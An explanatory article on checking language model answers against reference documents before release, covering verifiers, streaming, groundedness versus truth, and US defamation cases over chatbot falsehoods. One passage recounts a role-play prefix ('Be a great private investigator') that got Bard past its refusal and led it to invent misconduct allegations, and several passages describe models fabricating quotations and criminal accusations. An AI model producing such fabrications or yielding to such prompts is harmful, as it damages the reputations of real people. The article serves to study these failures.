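# Checking language model answers against outside sources before release, and where the checks fail

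## What an output check compares with what

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Some of what these models write is false or unsupported by the documents at hand, but sounds as confident as the rest. This is usually called hallucination. One response is an output check, a program separate from the model that examines a finished or partly finished answer before the user sees it. Some output checks look for abuse or private data. Factual checks compare the answer with a reference corpus, such as a company's manuals, a database of court decisions or search engine results.

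People who build and study these systems disagree about how far such a check can be relied on. Some want developers to check facts before release, some would check only against documents the developer has supplied, and some expect more from models that decline to answer when unsure. Much of the disagreement depends on what the program compares with what.

### Why fluent text can be false

A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text to give high probability to words that plausibly come next. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that the model does not generally copy from any particular work. For people who appear often in the training text, its predictions tend to be accurate. For obscure people, it produces whatever usually appears in sentences of that kind. ChatGPT 3.5 generated the false claim that Lemley, a law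 professor who has written about trade secrets, was liable for misappropriating them. Such passages even include invented quotations from reputable newspapers, because real reports of misconduct contain quotations.

Cleaner training text would be of limited help in preventing wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can't work out a birthday from patterns in language, so the date has to be in the training text.

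Their proof works by turning the model into a classifier. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half drawn at random from the plausible falsehoods, and count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_c is the share of the pile that the model misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and in the training text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates, and ordinary training reduces δ. So a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was correct. A related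 bound implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, because facts seen once are a statistical proxy for facts never seen.

This holds for models fresh from that first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program that answered from a fixed table and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could push models toward saying "I don't know", but most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings steer later training also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

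### Fetching before writing, checking after

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes, so that it can base its answer on them. An output check starts with the written answer. Many systems have both, and the two are easy to confuse because they may use the same documents.

RAG alone does not force the model to follow what the search found. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, gives the example of a question about the Eiffel Tower. A database returns the right facts (built 1887–1889, 330 metres high), but the model still answers 1950 and 500 metres. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but point out that the model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

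### Where the check sits

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what a checking account costs. An input filter first screens the question and can reject abuse or mask personal data. Retrieval then fetches the bank's fee schedule. The model writes an answer, the output check compares it with the fee schedule, and the user interface displays whatever passes, perhaps with a link or a warning. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents the company's toolkit for such filters, also covers rules that steer a conversation over several turns and checks on the model's calls to outside tools. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms* divides a system more broadly into the model, a safety system, the instructions and source material, and the user's experience.

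An output check uses a verifier, a model or rule that decides whether evidence supports a claim. Many verifiers test whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim. For example, a bank's fee schedule that lists a monthly charge of $10 entails "the account costs ten dollars a month" and contradicts "the account is free to maintain". It is neutral towards "other banks charge more", which it neither supports nor rules out.

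The verifier in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* is just a language model with a short prompt. The prompt contains the retrieved passages as evidence and the answer as a hypothesis, forbids outside knowledge, and asks whether the evidence entails the hypothesis, yes or no. The answer is blocked if the verifier outputs "no" or hits its length limit before reaching a verdict, since the software then assigns a score of zero. For questions without documents, the toolkit falls back on generating two more answers and testing whether they agree with the original. This compares the model with itself, so a falsehood that the model produces every time will pass.

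### What happens to an answer that fails

The developer decides in advance what happens when an answer fails the check. The simplest option is to block the answer and display a stock reply. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a system that does this using scores. The developer sets a threshold, such as 0.7, and the system blocks any answer that scores lower.

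Blocking throws out the good sentences with the bad. One tool from the company Guardrails AI instead deletes only the sentences it judges to be hallucinated. But deletion can leave the remaining text incoherent, as katelynrothney (2024) complains on Microsoft's blog in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*. When Microsoft's detector flags a sentence, the system sends it back to a language model with the source document. If the document contains relevant information, the model rewrites the sentence to agree with it; if not, the system may delete the sentence. This all happens before the user sees anything.

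The check can also release the answer with a warning. A sample warning from NVIDIA reads "The previous answer is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate." vLLM's software can put the warning in the answer or in a machine-readable header, and the surrounding application can then show a disclaimer or send the answer to a person for review. A reviewer can look up information that the corpus lacks, but nobody can read everything a busy chatbot produces. The software can also log the failure without telling the user.

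### The trouble with word-by-word display

Most of these actions work only if the user hasn't read the answer yet. Chatbots usually display text as the model produces it, which shortens the wait. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that the first words took an average of 0.55 seconds to appear with this kind of display and 3.68 seconds without it. The longest wait without it was over seven seconds. If a check needs the whole answer before the user sees any of it, the user has the longer wait again.

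OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two options for developers. They can hold the answer until every check has finished, which is the default, or display it immediately and risk briefly showing bad content before a check catches it.

One compromise is to check the answer in pieces. The default mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* holds back each stretch of text until it has been scanned. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends stretches of 200 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for detecting hallucinations, because the verifier needs context. Checking 128 tokens at a time shortens the delay but can miss a problem that runs across two stretches. NVIDIA's sample configuration sends text to the user immediately and checks it shortly afterwards, so the offending words may already be on the screen before the check blocks the answer.

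Research on filters for harmful content has studied the timing of checks in more detail, and the same reasoning applies to checking facts. *SentGuard* (2026) compares checking after every token, after every sentence and once at the end. For an answer of 300 tokens in 12 sentences, that means 300 calls to the checker, 12 calls or one. Checking every token catches problems earliest, but the checker mostly judges incomplete sentences. A single check at the end covers the whole answer but comes too late to stop text that has already been displayed. *SentGuard* opts for checking after every sentence. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), some products feed unfinished text to a checker trained on complete answers.

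Even a check that waits for a full sentence can flag a claim that the answer is about to withdraw, as in "The director resigned in March. That was the rumour, at least, and the agency denied it." AWS's check has a similar problem when it scores whether an answer addresses the question. One relevant stretch makes the whole answer relevant, so the system can't declare an answer irrelevant until the last stretch has arrived, by which time the user may have read all of it.

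### Three questions that look like one

"Hallucination" covers two different faults, false output and unsupported output. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) classes content that is wrong about the world as a factuality problem and content that departs from the prompt or the supplied context as a faithfulness problem. It adds that researchers still use several overlapping classification schemes. For output checks, it helps to separate three questions.

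- Does the text occur in the corpus? Lookup answers this. It searches for a string, a quotation or an identifier such as a case number, and ignores what the words mean.
- Does a given document support the claim? This is groundedness, and it has nothing to do with whether the document is right.
- Is the claim true? That depends on the facts, whatever any one document contains.

A source can contain an answer's exact words without supporting the answer. Henderson and colleagues describe a Google search for what to do when someone has a seizure. Google displayed words taken directly from a web page, but the page had listed them as things *not* to do. A lookup would still have found the words there.

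A document can support a claim that is false. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a user asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The tool corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%," which omits the date. If the rate has changed since July 2024, the corrected answer is grounded in the source but wrong. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, which implies that the tool can't do this for them.

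A claim can be true even if the reference does not support it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) describe two definitions of hallucination that often share the name. Under the faithfulness definition, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the correctness definition, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific, checkable and false. The definitions give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that is missing from the reference. For example, if the reference answer is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, on the Seine", the added detail makes the answer hallucinated under the first definition but not the second.

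The difference is large in practice. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 model answers for correctness, letting them use outside sources where the reference didn't settle the matter, and ran a strict entailment check on the same answers. The check made 474 errors, and in 468 of them it flagged an answer that the human annotator had accepted. This is close to a worst case because the references were only a few words long, and a longer document would presumably support more of what a good answer contains. The strict definition can also be the right one for summaries, where Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness to the source is often exactly what the developer wants.

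### An invented answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the director of a public agency. Neither the agency nor the director exists outside this example. The answer makes five claims:

1. The director's appointment came in 2019.
2. A newspaper quoted the director in certain words, which the answer gives in quotation marks.
3. A study, which the answer cites by title, found that complaints fell 12%.
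4. The director's reforms caused the fall.
5. The director is the most effective that the agency has had.

The claims get harder to check in that order.

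## The view that developers should check facts before release

A false answer about the agency's director would hurt the director more than the user. The user can doubt the quotation and search for it, but the director may never learn that the chatbot produced it, and can't stop the chatbot from repeating it to the next person who asks. Only the developer can check every answer before anyone reads it, and on this view the developer owes that check to the people the answers describe.

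The law professor Eugene Volokh worked out a detailed version of the argument. Columbia Journalism Review traces it to March 2023, when Volokh asked ChatGPT about some people in the news. One answer falsely stated that a public figure, whom Volokh calls R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and backed this with an invented Reuters quotation. In *Large Libel Models?*, published that August, Volokh argues that existing US defamation law could make AI companies liable for some answers of this kind. On The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog where he serialised the article, he predicts that an employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant will often decide based on the first answer. The applicant may never find out why the employer lost interest. More reliable chatbots could make this worse, because users will have less reason to look further.

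According to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a defamation plaintiff in the US must show that a false statement of fact reached a third party and harmed the plaintiff's reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant published the statement knowing it was false or seriously doubting it. A private person generally has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Volokh's proposal for a blocking table is about actual malice, while his other proposals are about negligence.

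### Volokh's four precautions

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh argues that a company acts with actual malice if it lets its chatbot keep repeating a claim that the company knows is false. The company doesn't know in advance that its chatbot will invent a crime for R.R., but R.R. can write in to point out that Reuters never printed the quotation attributed to it and that no record of a federal prosecution exists. An employee can confirm this with a few searches. Volokh proposes a program that checks the chatbot's output against a table of assertions that the company knows to be false, and deletes any it finds. Engineers write the program once, and staff add a row after each valid complaint, without changing the model.

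Volokh compares the company to a reporter. If the subject of a story tells the reporter that the central accusation is wrong, the reporter can't ignore this and publish. Even a bookshop can be liable once it learns that a particular book it sells is libellous. Volokh thinks the company should have to prove that it can't build the check. A developer whose model scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam might struggle to convince a court that it can't detect a person's name in a sentence about an embezzlement conviction.

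A simple word search based on the table wouldn't be enough, because a model often words its answers differently each time. Volokh concedes that even a more sophisticated filter would delete some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some rewordings of the false claim. He accepts these errors because the law would require only reasonable steps. He also doesn't worry much about users who deliberately trick the filter, since few people would bother and those who did would know to distrust the result.

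Users may get around a safeguard without meaning to. Henderson and colleagues found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, declined to answer a plain question about what Henderson had been accused of. When they began the question with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed allegations of academic misconduct, all false. That safeguard came from training and not from a filter on the output, but a curious user might type the same phrase innocently.

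Volokh also limits what the company has to investigate. If the chatbot accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the accused person denies it, Volokh is inclined to think that the company shouldn't have to find out who is right. The duty he proposes therefore covers questions that an employee can settle with a search. In the agency director example, it would cover the invented quotation and probably the study, if no such study exists. It wouldn't require the company to determine whether the director's reforms caused complaints to fall.

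A blocking table does nothing until somebody complains, and by then an employer may already have turned the applicant down. Volokh's other precautions would operate from the start. The best known is a test of whether any quotation in an answer appears in the training data. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he suggests that a company might be negligent if it omits this test. The test is a lookup, which is also why people call copyright filters easy. Outside fiction, an invented quotation attributed to a real newspaper has no obvious value to anyone. Checking the training data alone wouldn't be enough for a chatbot that searches the web, since that data can't contain a statement made this morning. Elsewhere Volokh describes the offending quotations as ones that appear neither in the training data nor anywhere on the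 internet, which avoids this problem but requires a much bigger search.

If the quotation test proves infeasible, Volokh would have the program stop using quotation marks, except where the user has asked for fiction or a hypothetical. In many of the tests he ran, most of the quotations were wrong. Quotation marks suggest to readers that the words are real, so a false accusation would do less damage without them. This would be a poor substitute, though, because the accusation would remain and the answer would lose the part that is easiest to check.

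The last precaution is automatic rechecking. Volokh asked GPT-4 for ten American law professors with criminal convictions. One of the two names it produced belonged to a real professor who, according to the answer, had faced allegations of plagiarism. When Volokh asked for more detail, its reply retracted the claim and included an apology. He argues that if a follow-up question can expose the error, the company could send that question automatically whenever an answer seems to allege misconduct by a named person, before showing the answer to the user.

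One exchange is weak evidence for this. A model that withdraws a false claim when questioned might also withdraw a true one, and the check still relies on the model itself. Asking for sources may not help either. The activist Robby Starbuck, whose lawsuit against Google is discussed below, alleges that Google's AI cited fabricated sources for its false claims. Rechecking against outside documents would be stronger, but the work involved depends on how many claims the program has to check.

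### What liability might do to answers

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh accepts that enforcing all this through the courts has drawbacks. Companies would have to defend weak claims as well as strong ones, at great expense, and juries might wrongly decide that a company could have used a safer design. OpenAI can afford good lawyers and the occasional loss, but a new competitor may not even be able to buy insurance. The cheapest defence would be to produce fewer statements about real people, including true ones. A program also can't reliably tell a public official from a private person, so precautions meant to protect private people could soften its answers about officials as well.

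Henderson and colleagues similarly worry that a developer could reduce its legal risk by training a model to make only positive statements about people, which is easier than making it accurate. Such a model would conceal the crimes of historical figures, and perhaps those of a living sexual predator.

Volokh replies that US law has accepted these problems in other industries. For example, it doesn't give makers of driverless cars immunity for the sake of innovation. He admits that a car crash is worse than a damaged reputation, and that whether to change the law is a hard question. In Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, a reviewer of his article thinks that the fear of excessive liability is overdone and that too little liability is the more reasonable fear. A private person may hear from a friend that a chatbot produces a false accusation about them, but be unable to show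 who else saw it or what harm followed. If the reviewer is right, lawsuits will give developers only a modest incentive to build output checks, however strong the moral case.

### How the design of a system affects liability

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley start with a different law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites in the US from most liability for content that somebody else provided. Search engines rely on it. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, for example, a federal appeals court held that it covered the text snippets Google displays under its search results.

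A system that answers only in quotations from existing pages looks much like a search engine, so Henderson and colleagues expect it to have the best chance of protection. It could still lose that protection if it changes the meaning of what it quotes, as Google did when it presented a list of things not to do during a seizure as things to do. Protection is less certain for retrieval-augmented generation, because the model may add a claim that appears in none of the retrieved documents. Citing a respectable source next to that claim can make matters worse. Protection is least likely for a model that writes freely from its training, because the company's own program composed the words.

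A company that never looks at what its chatbot writes may be safer in court than one that tries to fix it. The more a company pays people to write and improve answers, the more those answers look like its own speech. Correcting errors can also show that the company knew about them, which helps a plaintiff prove fault. Henderson and colleagues think this incentive is backwards, since one original purpose of Section 230 was to encourage websites to filter content. They point to a lesser-known part of the law that protects good-faith removal of objectionable material, and argue that a developer should never face greater liability for trying in good faith to remove falsehoods.

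They would also have courts ask whether the developer had used standard practices to reduce false speech, rather than ask about the AI's state of mind, since it has none. A developer that had used those practices would be safe from liability. The practices might include a system for handling complaints, but a chatbot writes each answer afresh, so there is often nothing to take down. People could also abuse such a system to remove true information, as they already do with copyright complaints.

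Henderson and colleagues are more cautious than Volokh about checking outputs. They wrote in 2023 that fact-checking requires a system to combine many sources and judge which ones to trust, and that this was especially hard at scale. They considered checking quotations and citations easier, but still an open research problem.

Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 applies to chatbots. In February 2026, Quinn Emanuel described the question as unresolved. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a conversation recorded that July, Volokh argues that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

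### Walters v. OpenAI

The developer won the first US ruling on a chatbot's false accusation. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes the case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the sections he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet, but after two more attempts it produced a summary in which the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within about ninety minutes that this was false, and Walters sued OpenAI.

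In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists three grounds for the ruling. The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as fact. OpenAI had given general warnings, ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open the link, and Riehl had a copy of the real complaint.

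The second ground was that Walters hadn't shown fault. He had argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing software it knew could hallucinate, but Cason rejected this under both standards. An expert for OpenAI had testified about its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company knew this particular answer was likely to be false. Finally, Walters had suffered no actual damages. ABA Journal adds that he couldn't get punitive damages either, because he hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

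AEI, a think tank, welcomes the ruling because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and leaves journalists responsible for verifying what they print. Others doubt that a warning should count so much. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) describes a court filing in which Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Fortune that a general statement of unreliability can weaken an accusation of murder, but that "a blanket disclaimer doesn't fix everything."

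The case is weaker evidence against Volokh's view than the result suggests. Nobody had told OpenAI about the falsehood, so the proposal to block claims after notice never came up. Comparing the answer with the complaint would have exposed the error, as it did when Riehl read the complaint, but ChatGPT didn't have it. A check that also lacked the complaint would have had nothing to compare the answer with, and the sensible course would have been to withhold the summary.

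### Starbuck v. Google

*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, under way in Delaware, is the first real test of notice. According to Adams (2026), Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024 about false statements from Bard, and exchanged emails with an employee. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced after those letters, between August 14 and October 17. They include claims that Starbuck committed sexual assault, has a criminal record and took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements are true.

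Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026. Both sides agreed, for the purposes of Google's motion, that Starbuck is a public figure who must prove actual malice. Adams held that the letters could help prove it if they identified these falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and those people then did nothing. She distinguished *Walters* partly for this reason and partly because Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence.

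The ruling decides very little about the facts. In Delaware a claim survives at this stage if success is possible, and Adams hadn't seen the letters. She also accepted, for now, an allegation that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about Starbuck, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google responded publicly that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into producing something misleading, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

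The list of statements also shows how Volokh's table might work in practice. Four of the 22 placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot, so a row for that claim could have stopped the later three. Most of the rest were variations on the claim that he had a criminal record. One mentioned a conviction for violating a restraining order, another a 2001 conviction for assault, and another a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. A row for one invented conviction wouldn't match the next. Google could have blocked every statement that Starbuck had committed a crime, at least until somebody verified it. That would do little harm when the person has no criminal record, but it would hide true statements about someone with a real conviction.

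Blocking a person's name entirely is even cruder. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements. Value the Markets' *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues Meta over AI responses about him* reports his account that Meta blacklisted his name, but that it still appeared in news stories Meta's AI displayed, and users could then ask for more information about him. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on whether blocking his name was enough.

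The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that handles personal data to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A person can ask for a correction without proving actual malice or a damaged reputation, so even a wrong birthday is covered. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without also blocking everything else about the person. Using a table to block specific false assertions would at least be narrower.

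### Real records, wrong summaries

A quotation test cannot catch some falsehoods. Quinn Emanuel describes *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which Bing's AI summary combined the lives of two men with almost the same name, an aerospace educator and a convicted terrorist. The educator's career and the terrorist's prison sentence were both real, and a lookup could have found a source for each, but the summary connected them with the word "however" as if they belonged to one man. The court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024, so there may never be a public ruling.

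The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) reports a subtler case from June 2026, in which Sergii Grybniak sued Google and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over answers that allegedly said a federal court had found fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had sued him for fraud and for selling crypto tokens without registration. The court ruled for the SEC on registration but left the fraud accusations undecided because the facts were in genuine dispute. The parties then settled without Grybniak admitting anything, and the final judgment included a $100,000 penalty.

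Neither suit depends on an invented quotation. One of the disputed answers uses the phrases "material misrepresentations" and "deceptive conduct", which both appear in the SEC's press release as descriptions of what the SEC alleged. The answer presented the allegations as a court's findings, but a lookup would find the phrases in the press release and pass the answer.

To catch this error, a verifier would have to work out who made each claim. Volokh notes that Grok's sample answer seems right to attribute the fraud claim to the SEC and wrong only in adding a court ruling, so the error is only a few words long. The record is also easy to misread, because the final judgment includes an injunction under two provisions from the part of securities law that deals with fraud. Grybniak argues that these two provisions require only negligence and don't establish intent to defraud.

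Grybniak also alleges that the answers continued after he told both companies about the errors. Volokh's exception for genuine disputes wouldn't obviously excuse the companies, because the court's decision is on the public record. But Grybniak's complaint is harder to check than whether Reuters printed a sentence, which takes a search. A checker would have to read a partial judgment and a settlement and understand the difference between them.

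Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over an error that should be easier to catch. The company alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. Customers cancelled contracts, and Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026. According to the complaint, the sources that Google cited next to the claim didn't support it. If that is right, Google's system already had the documents it needed to check the answer.

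## The view that answers should be checked only against supplied documents

Some developers would limit output checks to comparing an answer with the documents supplied with it, which might have caught the error about Wolf River. They leave it to whoever wrote those documents to make sure they are true.

Checking only against supplied documents works best when the documents belong to the company that runs the chatbot. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* describes a support assistant for a fictional shop that accepts free returns within 30 days, except for undergarments, swimwear and earrings. The shop's policy determines whether it takes back earrings, so the policy document can hardly be wrong about that, whereas a newspaper can be wrong about whether a politician went to prison. For claims about a company's own rules, such as a shop's returns,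 a bank's fees or an employer's leave, groundedness and truth almost coincide. Customer records and stock levels can be wrong, but the company keeps those records and can correct them.

In an example from NVIDIA, a customer wants to return some nose rings. The assistant replies that jewellery, including nose rings, isn't eligible, but the shop's policy mentions only earrings. Outside sources couldn't settle the question, because the shop hasn't decided. The answer gets a trustworthiness score of 0.58 from software made by the company Cleanlab. This is below the cut-off of 0.7, so the customer gets a stock reply or a human agent, who can decide. The same cut-off also stops a harmless answer. When a customer asks for a phone number, the assistant's reply that it can't provide one scores 0.45, partly because the policy contains no contact details.

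This approach is also attractive because it is fast. Checking whether an answer is true requires finding evidence and deciding which evidence to believe. When the developer supplies the evidence, the checker only has to compare the answer with it, and a small model can do that in a fraction of a second.

### HaluGate, step by step

HaluGate is a check of this kind from vLLM. It relies on the tool calls, such as database lookups, that chatbots often make before they answer. The tool's result is already passing through the system, so HaluGate can use it as the reference without running its own search. It checks the answer with three small models.

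The first model is a classifier that uses the user's question to predict whether the answer will need checking. It flags questions like "When was Einstein born?" but not requests like "Write a poem about autumn." This saves time and avoids warning a user that a poem contains unsupported claims. vLLM trained the classifier on 50,000 examples and reports 96.4% accuracy on held-out ones. But the classifier uses only the question, and it treats requests for an opinion as not needing a check. A user who asked for the chatbot's opinion of the agency's director might therefore get an invented quotation that HaluGate never checked.

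If the question needs checking and a tool has returned a result, HaluGate passes the result, the question and the answer to a second model, which labels each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated. HaluGate keeps the hallucination labels that meet a confidence threshold, 0.8 by default, and joins neighbouring ones into a span.

The third model compares each flagged span with the tool's result. If the result entails the span, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm. If the result is neutral, HaluGate treats the span as unverifiable and gives it a severity of 2. If the result contradicts the span, the severity is 4.

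In the Eiffel Tower example, the model gets the date and the height wrong although the database supplied the right ones. The classifier's confidence that the question needs checking is 87%, above its threshold of 60%, so HaluGate stores the database result until the answer arrives. The second model then flags "1950" and "500 meters" but not "Paris", which matches the database. The third model classifies both spans as contradicting the database result. HaluGate attaches a machine-readable note listing the two spans and a severity of 4, and the developer's settings determine what the user sees. The right verdict would be "unverifiable" for a true addition that the database result doesn't mention, such as the name of the company that built the tower.

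The median times for the steps add up to 76 milliseconds, with 12 for the classifier, 1 for extracting the tool's result, 45 for labelling tokens and 18 for sorting the spans. vLLM gives a 99th-percentile total of 162 milliseconds. Writing the answer takes 5 to 30 seconds, so users won't notice the added delay. But labelling alone takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of reference text and 365 with 16,000, so these totals apply better to a short database result than to a long manual.

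Accuracy is the weak point. Two measures matter here. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of hallucinations that get flagged. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The token-labelling model alone has an F1 of 59% on hallucinated tokens. F1 is high only when both precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations that are caught) are high. According to vLLM, the model misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are wrong. A precision of 67% and a recall of 53%, for example, would give an F1 of 59%.

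The third model can improve precision by discarding false flags, but it can't improve recall because it only receives spans that the second model has already flagged. A developer could lower the second model's threshold to catch more errors and use the third model to filter the extra flags, but vLLM gives no F1 for the models working together. A single model it trained to do both jobs reached only 21.7%. vLLM tells readers that HaluGate will catch such errors before their users do, but by its own figures many would get through.

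HaluGate also can't check an answer when no tool has supplied anything. If a model writes from memory that Einstein was born in 1900, HaluGate has nothing to compare the claim with, so it marks the answer as factual but unverified. That mark is accurate, but a false accusation against Volokh's R.R. would get the same mark as a correct birthday. HaluGate would therefore be little help to most of the people who have sued over false accusations.

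### Language models as checkers

NVIDIA's fact-checking step, the yes-or-no prompt to a language model, is part of its NeMo Guardrails toolkit. The developer writes rules for which questions need checking, such as checking every answer about a financial report and ignoring small talk, as there is no separate classifier to decide this. NVIDIA warns that the step depends heavily on how well the model follows the prompt, and suggests two purpose-built alternatives, AlignScore and Lynx, for developers whose model doesn't follow it reliably.

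OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check that must find its own evidence in documents the developer has uploaded. A language model searches them for passages relevant to the answer, then judges whether those passages contradict it or fail to support it. OpenAI tested this on 300 statements it wrote about 15 financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. Half of the statements were supported by the filings, and the rest were contradicted or unsupported.

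OpenAI scored the check mainly by ROC AUC, the probability that the check rates a random bad statement as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing would score 0.5. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.876. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 0.934, and the larger GPT-5 scored lowest, at 0.854. When OpenAI set the default model's threshold to catch 80% of the bad statements, about 81% of the statements it flagged were bad. Half of the test statements were bad, so this share would be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes.

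This check is far slower than HaluGate. The median time ranged from about 7 seconds for the default model, which a customer might accept, to 34 seconds for GPT-5. One GPT-5 request in twenty took more than eight and a half minutes, which is too long for a customer to wait for a reply.

Adding documents can make the check worse. The default model's score fell from 0.914 with three filings in the store to 0.802 with a store about a hundred times that size. OpenAI explains that searching a large store returns passages that resemble the claim but aren't relevant to it. GPT-5 was an exception and scored highest with the largest store, but OpenAI still recommends using a few concise, authoritative sources. That advice fits the case for checking against documents a company knows well.

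The two companies also handle checker failures in opposite ways. NVIDIA's software blocks the answer when it runs out of space for a verdict, which annoys users. If OpenAI's model returns garbled output, the software records an error and treats the answer as unflagged, which lets unchecked answers through. A developer who doesn't read the documentation closely may not know which behavior applies.

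An older guide, OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), shows how easily such a check can look better than it is. GPT-4o wrote customer service policies and conversations about them, then scored each sentence of the assistant's replies against the policies. OpenAI reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00, and concludes that the check accurately identifies hallucinations. But its code treats accurate answers rather than hallucinations as the positive class, so the recall figure means that the check passed every sentence from accurate answers. A check that passed every sentence without reading it would get the same two scores if 97% of the sentences came from accurate answers. The ten sample conversations OpenAI displays are all accurate.

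In the guide's example of a correct answer, a customer wants to return a shirt, and the assistant offers a full refund because the order is less than 30 days old. The policy does allow refunds within 30 days, but nothing in the conversation gives the date of the order. To check an answer about a particular customer, the software needs that customer's records as well as the policy.

### What counts as support

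Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell grounding checks, but they define "supported" differently. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as one claim, which must follow entirely from the supplied texts. Google's example is a sentence that names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars of *Titanic*. Winslet was in the film, but the sentence as a whole is false, so it counts as unsupported. The check takes less than half a second and accepts up to 200 reference texts of 10,000 characters each.

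Google also returns a score for the whole answer, which approximates the share of its claims that are supported. An answer with one correct sentence about the film's director and the false one about its cast scores 0.54. Similarly, an answer with nine supported sentences and one reporting an invented criminal conviction would score about 0.9, and a developer who released everything above 0.7 would release it. Developers can also request a separate score for each claim, and they should do so if they are worried about defamation.

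AWS's default check is strict and marks an answer down for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. AWS also offers a looser version for answers that include reasoning or chat. Google instead exempts sentences such as "Here is what I found," which assert nothing that needs a source.

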